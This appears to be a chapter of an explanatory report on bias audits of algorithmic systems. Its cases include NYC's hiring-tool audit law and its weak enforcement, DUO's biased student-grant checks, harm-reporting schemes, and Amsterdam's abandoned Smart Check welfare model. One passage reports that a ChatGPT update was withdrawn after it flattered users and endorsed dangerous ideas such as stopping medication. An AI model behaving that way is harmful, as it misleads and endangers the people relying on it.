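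The researchers found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job separately. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published an audit report, although more than 98% of them use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Some of that software falls outside the law, and the researchers probably missed some audits, so the difference doesn't measure how many companies broke the law. But the law requires a new audit every year that a tool stays in use, and the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

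In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined. Each audit contained one or more sets of comparisons, such as the set covering all racial groups, and 23% of these sets had a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those sets, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

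The 53% figure is consistent with the earlier study, where, by Gerchick and colleagues' count, 96% of ratios were above 0.8. A full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one that low. Some of the low ratios may come from groups so small that a few people could change the result.

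Auditors didn't always calculate the ratios the same way. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate of any group. Dividing by a lower rate can hide a low ratio. If the groups' selection rates are 60%, 50% and 42%, dividing the lowest by the highest gives 0.70, but an auditor who uses the 50% group as the comparison will report 0.84. The researchers attribute most of these cases to different interpretations of which groups to include, since the rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

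### Audits based on other people's data

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't tell what the remaining 9% used.

The rules allow test data when there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, but the department has set no standard for statistical significance or for the test data. In one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores give every group a ratio close to 1 on average, whatever the real tool does. In another audit, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

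An employer that doesn't ask applicants their race or sex can also end up relying on test data, because the department doesn't allow auditors to infer either. This avoids the errors of methods such as BISG, but it lets an employer get a more flattering audit by collecting less information.

Audits based on real applicants may contain little information about a particular employer. The law lets several employers share one audit of the same tool, even if they hire for different jobs. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own records, but those may be a tiny part of the total, and a first-time user doesn't have to contribute any. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the company whose website they were on.

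Gerchick and colleagues found several reports with matching results. For example, JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the video-interview company HireVue, and these audits seemed to include results from the same analyses. The law allows shared audits, so this isn't evidence of wrongdoing. But if the employers set different cutoffs, the same figures can't describe what happened to applicants at each company.

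### How missing data could turn a pass into a fail

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires employers to publish the number of these applicants, but not how the tool treated them.

The city's example with a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants leaves out 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. The table shows how much leaving them out can affect the ratio, assuming that all 250 lack a recorded race and that the white selection rate stays the same.

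| Assumption about the 250 people | Lowest ratio for Black applicants | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the audit does | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 38 are Black, the same share as among known applicants | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| All are Black | 0.51 | 1.27 |

Gerchick and colleagues did similar calculations for the real audits. If all the applicants whose group was unknown belonged to the group being examined, and the tool had rejected them all, 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants were divided between groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

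Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools have adverse impact. Even the 28% assumes that the tool rejected every unknown applicant in the group, which is very unlikely. The calculations show that many published passing results depend on what happened to people the audit left out. Publishing the selection rate for unknown applicants would reduce this uncertainty with little extra work.

Some companies nevertheless made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool on anything.

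### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how the city's department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for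 help, but it used neither when it assessed these companies.

The 17 are only possible violations, and a single company could account for several. But the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the comparison leaves out every company that had published no audit, where the most serious violations would be.

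The department relied mainly on complaints, and received very few. State auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's public helpline, to complain about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline would bring in few complaints, because applicants can't easily complain about a missing audit if they don't know that the employer used a tool, or whether the law covers it.

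The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including training staff, tracking complaints, checking that employers renew their audits, and asking for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential problems. These refusals leave the main weakness in place, because an employer that publishes nothing is still unlikely to be noticed.

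Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. DCI produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. But its account of the main findings agrees with those of DLA Piper and the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

### What the city changed in 2026

The clearest change has been at the department, where Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner early in the year. The department now has a bigger budget, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In the autumn, Levine set out a strategy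 for regulating AI that emphasised enforcing existing laws, as The Chief reported in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

The department's refusal to look for violations without a complaint predates Levine, so a better-funded department could reverse it. But the new priorities also include prices, subscriptions and customer-service chatbots, so the department will have to divide its staff between those and hiring audits.

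The law's main requirements had not changed by August, when the Washington Legal Foundation described them. The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how such tools affect city employees, including in hiring, but doesn't change other employers' duties.

### The case for the law

Much of this criticism was possible only because the law made employers publish audit results. These results became the first public record of bias audits of hiring tools, and Gerchick and colleagues have compiled them into a dataset that anyone can check. Bommasani and colleagues learned more about pymetrics, but only with the vendor's consent.

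In some ways, the law also requires more than the voluntary pymetrics audit covered. Audits must report results for combined groups, such as Black women, and results from live use where enough records exist. More than half of the published audits contained a ratio below 0.8, which companies would have had good reason to keep private if publication were voluntary.

The lack of a pass mark is easier to defend than the scope rule. With 23 ratios in an audit, many of them for small groups, a strict threshold of 0.8 would fail some fair tools by chance. Employers whose tools scored just below it would also have a strong reason to look for more flattering data. Requiring further investigation when a ratio is low would avoid some of these problems.

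The law may have changed employers' behaviour even without much enforcement. Some stopped using the tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether that helped applicants is unclear, because the law doesn't require anyone to measure bias in the human decisions that replaced the tools.

A city can also strengthen an existing disclosure requirement. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, that the agency publish all audits in one place, and that old versions stay available. They also want auditors to use the cutoffs employers actually use and explain how missing data could affect the results.

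These changes would improve the audits that employers publish but do little about tools that employers treat as exempt, so the scope rule needs fixing first. The city could cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, or at least make employers register such tools and give a reason for any exemption they claim. Inspectors would then have a written claim to check when an employer has posted no audit.

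### Other mandates in late 2026

Few employers elsewhere have a comparable duty. The EU regulation that added Article 4a to the AI Act also postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, including most hiring tools, to December 2027.

Illinois has taken almost the opposite approach to New York City. Since 1 January 2026 it has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for race or other protected traits. It requires employers to tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions, but doesn't require an audit, so an employer can break the law without measuring anything that would reveal the violation. As of June, state officials had postponed the detailed rules on notices, according to the Washington Legal Foundation.

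Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about a tool's purpose and the data it uses. It doesn't require bias audits either, but courts may consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when deciding a discrimination claim. This gives employers some reason to run tests, but they don't have to publish the results. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed it in 2025.

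Federal policy has moved the other way. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, and more than a year later the Justice Department and the EEOC turned against the federal guidelines. New York City's audits don't depend on those guidelines, because the city's rules define the impact ratio themselves. But the rules take their race and sex categories from a federal form employers use to report the make-up of their workforce, so a change to that form could force the city to write its own categories.

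## Correcting what the checks find

New York City's law requires employers to measure a disparity but not to correct it. Correcting one takes several more steps, and the people who find a fault often lack the authority to fix it.

### From a finding to a remedy

Suppose an employer's monthly count shows that its screening tool recommends women for one job at 0.70 of the men's rate.

| Step | What happens | Who needs authority |
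|---|---|---|
| Confirm the gap | Analysts repeat the count on new applications and look for missing records | Analysts, to see the records without permission from the team that runs the tool |
| Find the cause | Analysts compare jobs and versions, then read some of the cases behind the gap | Someone who can require answers from the vendor and the hiring department |
| Choose a remedy | The employer changes, restricts or withdraws the tool | A manager who can overrule the department that wants to keep it |
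| Measure again | Analysts test the changed tool on every group | Someone who did not design the remedy |
| Reopen past decisions | Reviewers reconsider the people affected | Someone who can change a decision and pay for the consequences |

Somebody also needs the power to suspend the tool during the first two steps. Otherwise, if the gap takes three months to explain, the tool will keep affecting applicants during that time.

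The remedy depends on the cause:

- If the tool predicts the wrong thing, it needs a new target, as the hospital tool that predicted cost did.
- If many suitable women score just below the cutoff, a lower threshold for everyone may help.
- If the training data contain biased verdicts or too few women, the vendor can retrain the model on better data.
- If the tool fails for one kind of job, the employer can limit it to the others.
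- If nobody can explain the gap or fix it at a reasonable cost, the employer should withdraw the tool.

The second measurement should use new applications, because a fix usually looks good on the cases its designers worked from. It should also cover groups that had no problem before, since a change that helps one group can harm another.

Reopening past decisions is harder, because a gap between groups doesn't show which rejections were wrong. If the employer has kept the old applications, it can run the corrected tool on them and have a recruiter read those whose result changes. By then the job has usually gone to someone else, so the most the employer can offer may be an interview for the next vacancy.

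### How students' appeals exposed a biased check

In the Netherlands, appeals led to the discovery of a biased system. The education agency DUO pays a grant to students who live away from their parents, and checks whether they do. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* examines the simple risk profile that DUO used from 2012 to 2023 to help choose whom to check. The profile used only a student's age, type of education and distance from the parental home.

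In June 2023 journalists reported that more than 95% of students appealing against DUO's decisions had a migration background, according to the timeline in Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*. The Dutch Ministry of Education (2023) told parliament that the minister had called the reports a disturbing signal and promised an independent investigation. DUO had no record of students' origins, so the national statistics office supplied totals covering more than 300,000 students. The foundation Algorithm Audit analysed these totals in its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024).

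| Stage, 2014 | Rate for students with a non-European migration background, relative to students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The profile rated them high risk | 2.0 times |
| Staff selected them for a home visit | 6.2 times |
| They had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

In the years studied, students with a non-European migration background made up 79–85% of those who appealed. DUO upheld appeals equally often whatever the student's origin. The officials who decided appeals could therefore treat every student alike and see nothing wrong, because the bias was in which students DUO had checked.

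The profile gave higher scores to vocational students and to those living near their parents, and both groups included many students with a non-European background. Staff added to the disparity when they picked cases from the ranked list. Even among students the profile rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but suggested that their instructions may have contributed, for example by excluding student residences from home visits. Scrapping the profile without changing the instructions could have left much of the bias in place.

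In October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory process was invalid. The government then decided to reverse every financial penalty from these checks between 2012 and June 2023 (Dutch Ministry of Education, 2026). The minister set aside €61 million for more than 10,000 students, according to LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*.

The refunds go to students of every origin, presumably including some who had broken the rules. In exchange, nobody has to work out, up to 11 years later, which of 10,000 students DUO would have left alone under a fair process.

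### Using reviewers' decisions as data

An organisation can record each time a reviewer overrides the system, and why, and analyse these overrides by group and type of case rather than wait for journalists to count its appeals.

Suppose recruiters reverse 12% of the screening tool's rejections of women and 4% of its rejections of men. The tool may be rejecting too many suitable women, or the recruiters may favour women, as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did when they worked without AI. To find out which, the employer can give a sample of the disputed applications to a panel that sees neither the tool's decision nor the recruiter's. The employer also needs to send recruiters a random sample of the rejections they would not normally open, because they can only reverse rejections they have read.

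Aggregate results can show which cases people should review. If the tool often misjudges people with career breaks, the employer can send all of their applications to a recruiter, who decides before seeing the tool's label. This uses the recruiter's limited time on the cases where review is most likely to change the decision.

But directing reviewers in this way can distort the next round of data. Suppose 5% of students in each of two groups of 1,000 misuse a grant. An agency that checks 300 students from the first group and 100 from the second will find 15 cases in the first and five in the second. If it divides next year's checks in proportion to those totals, it will again check three times as many students from the first group, even though misuse is equally common in both.

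The agency should instead compare cases found per check and keep checking some people at random. DUO's random sample was too small for Algorithm Audit to separate any real difference in misuse between groups from the effect of extra checks.

### Collecting reports from the people affected

Overrides and appeals reach only the organisation that made the decision. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) proposed a broader system in which anyone affected by a particular AI system could report bad experiences. An administrator would analyse the reports together as they arrive, and certain patterns would trigger action.

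The third part distinguishes the proposal from an ordinary complaints system. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint to the company concerned and requires a reply, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had resulted from analysing the complaints as a whole. By contrast, US health agencies monitor reports of vaccine side effects for any that appear unusually often, and investigate those.

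What an administrator can do about a pattern depends on its relationship to the system.

| Administrator | Example | Possible action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI collecting reports about ChatGPT | Return to an earlier version | Can ignore or hide the results |
| Customer | A hospital whose doctors use AI to write up appointments | Restrict its use and press the developer for a fix | Can't change the model itself |
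| Outsider | A regulator or campaign group | Publicity or legal action | Sees little beyond the reports, and may run out of money |

Informal reports led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025, about a week after its release. Users had complained online that it flattered them and endorsed dangerous ideas, such as stopping their medication. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault was easy to demonstrate and often funny, so the complaints spread. A less dramatic fault that affects a small group is unlikely to get the same attention.

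### Who reports, and who doesn't

A group may send more reports because the system harms it more, or because its members are more willing to complain. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, showed how to allow for this. Their method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system affects:

$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{\text{share of reports} \,/\, \text{share of population}}{\text{relative reporting rate}}$$

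A group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. Its relative reporting rate is its number of reports per harmful decision, divided by the same figure for everyone.

Suppose women over 40 are 10% of a tool's applicants but send 20% of the complaints.

| Their reporting rate compared with the average | Their risk of harm compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Half | 4 times |
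| Equal | 2 times |
| 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| Twice | Equal |

An analyst can't tell from the complaints which row is right, and has to justify a limit on the reporting rate from other evidence, such as a survey of rejected applicants. Harm can also go unnoticed. If the women faced twice the average risk but reported half as readily, they would still send exactly 10% of the complaints.

The researchers tested the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They ran the reports in chronological order through a betting test of the kind used for live monitoring, looking for any of 29 age and sex groups that made up more than twice its expected share of reports. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. Published studies did not confirm the pattern among young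 men until later.

The result shows that a few dozen reports can be enough to find a badly affected group, but vaccines are a favourable case. The researchers already knew which side effect to look for, and doctors and manufacturers have to report some adverse events. A rejected job applicant may not know that the employer used AI, let alone that the AI treated a similar applicant better. The method also can't detect a fault that harms every group equally, because no group would then send more than its share of reports.

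Dai and colleagues acknowledge that organised campaigns could also flood a system with false complaints, much as people post hostile reviews of products they have never used. Reports are therefore better for deciding what to investigate than for estimating how often harm occurs.

### Amsterdam's plan for Smart Check

Amsterdam followed nearly all the usual advice when it built a model to screen welfare applications, but still abandoned it after a live trial. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. The reporters instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals.

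Caseworkers in Amsterdam send suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would choose fewer and better cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reported that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess.

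The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry in the Algorithm Register, an employee would check each flagged application before any full investigation, and another would make the final decision.

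### The bias tests and the correction

Before the live trial, the city ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports results for the original model that look different depending on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
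|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who deserved no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often by that measure, but was wrong about them less often by the last one. The dispute over COMPAS involved a similar conflict between measures.

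The city's choice also had a weakness. About 40% of non-Dutch applicants deserved no investigation, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants. So even if the city had cut the non-Dutch figure in the second row to 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who deserved no investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants who deserved none.

To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. This nearly removed the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city hadn't tested for.

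### The outside advice

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes the MIT Technology Review article. The Participation Council, 15 people representing those who receive benefits, did not approve it. Its objections persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age. In March 2022, two months before the city ran its first bias test, the council called for the project to end. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

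Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of smaller groups, such as migrant women. Amsterdam's elected council learned about the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The biases changed direction.

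| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before launch | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer. It was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation, although internal tests had suggested a 20% improvement in accuracy.

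Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but the reporters found it harder to explain why the biases had changed.

Some of that change may have been due to chance. If the applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, z would be about 1.4. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, it would be about 2.1. The city also admitted that deciding which applications deserved investigation was partly subjective, and every figure in the table depends on those decisions.

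Accounts of the pilot disagree on whether caseworkers also reviewed the applications that the model screened. The MIT Technology Review article describes a parallel review, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. A parallel review would have made it much easier to tell whether the model or the mix of applicants had changed.

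The project team wanted another 12 months, but its manager conceded that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates that the project cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The public Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still presents the results from before the pilot as the system's advantages. These include fairer treatment of nearly every group and better judgement than staff.

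### Two readings of the case

On one reading, the checks worked. Amsterdam looked for bias in Smart Check, measured the model again in live use and stopped it within months. DUO's profile ran for 11 years and led to refunds for more than 10,000 students. The comparison strongly supports live measurement, because Smart Check had passed its tests before launch. It also shows that the authority to stop a model matters, since the people who ran the project would have continued.

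On the other reading, the city should never have built the model. The Participation Council objected mainly on grounds of proportionality, and no bias test could have answered that objection. De Zwart argued that past behaviour is not a legitimate basis for judging what people will do, and suggested that the city look instead for people who are entitled to benefits but don't claim them. Mistakes by such a system would do much less harm. In June 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism recommended that public bodies stop using data-driven profiling in their work, as reported in Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026).

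Safeguards may also do little to gain the trust of the people affected. A hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions, according to a study reported in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*.

The second reading is persuasive about the order of events. The city spent years trying to make the model fair before its elected council could debate whether to score applicants at all, a question that would have come first under Green's institutional oversight. The reading is less persuasive as a defence of what replaced the model. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whose choices its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals, and DUO's staff had made their profile's bias worse. Withdrawing a system is also a remedy, so the city needs to measure its results. By June 2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised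 report on bias in its caseworkers' decisions.
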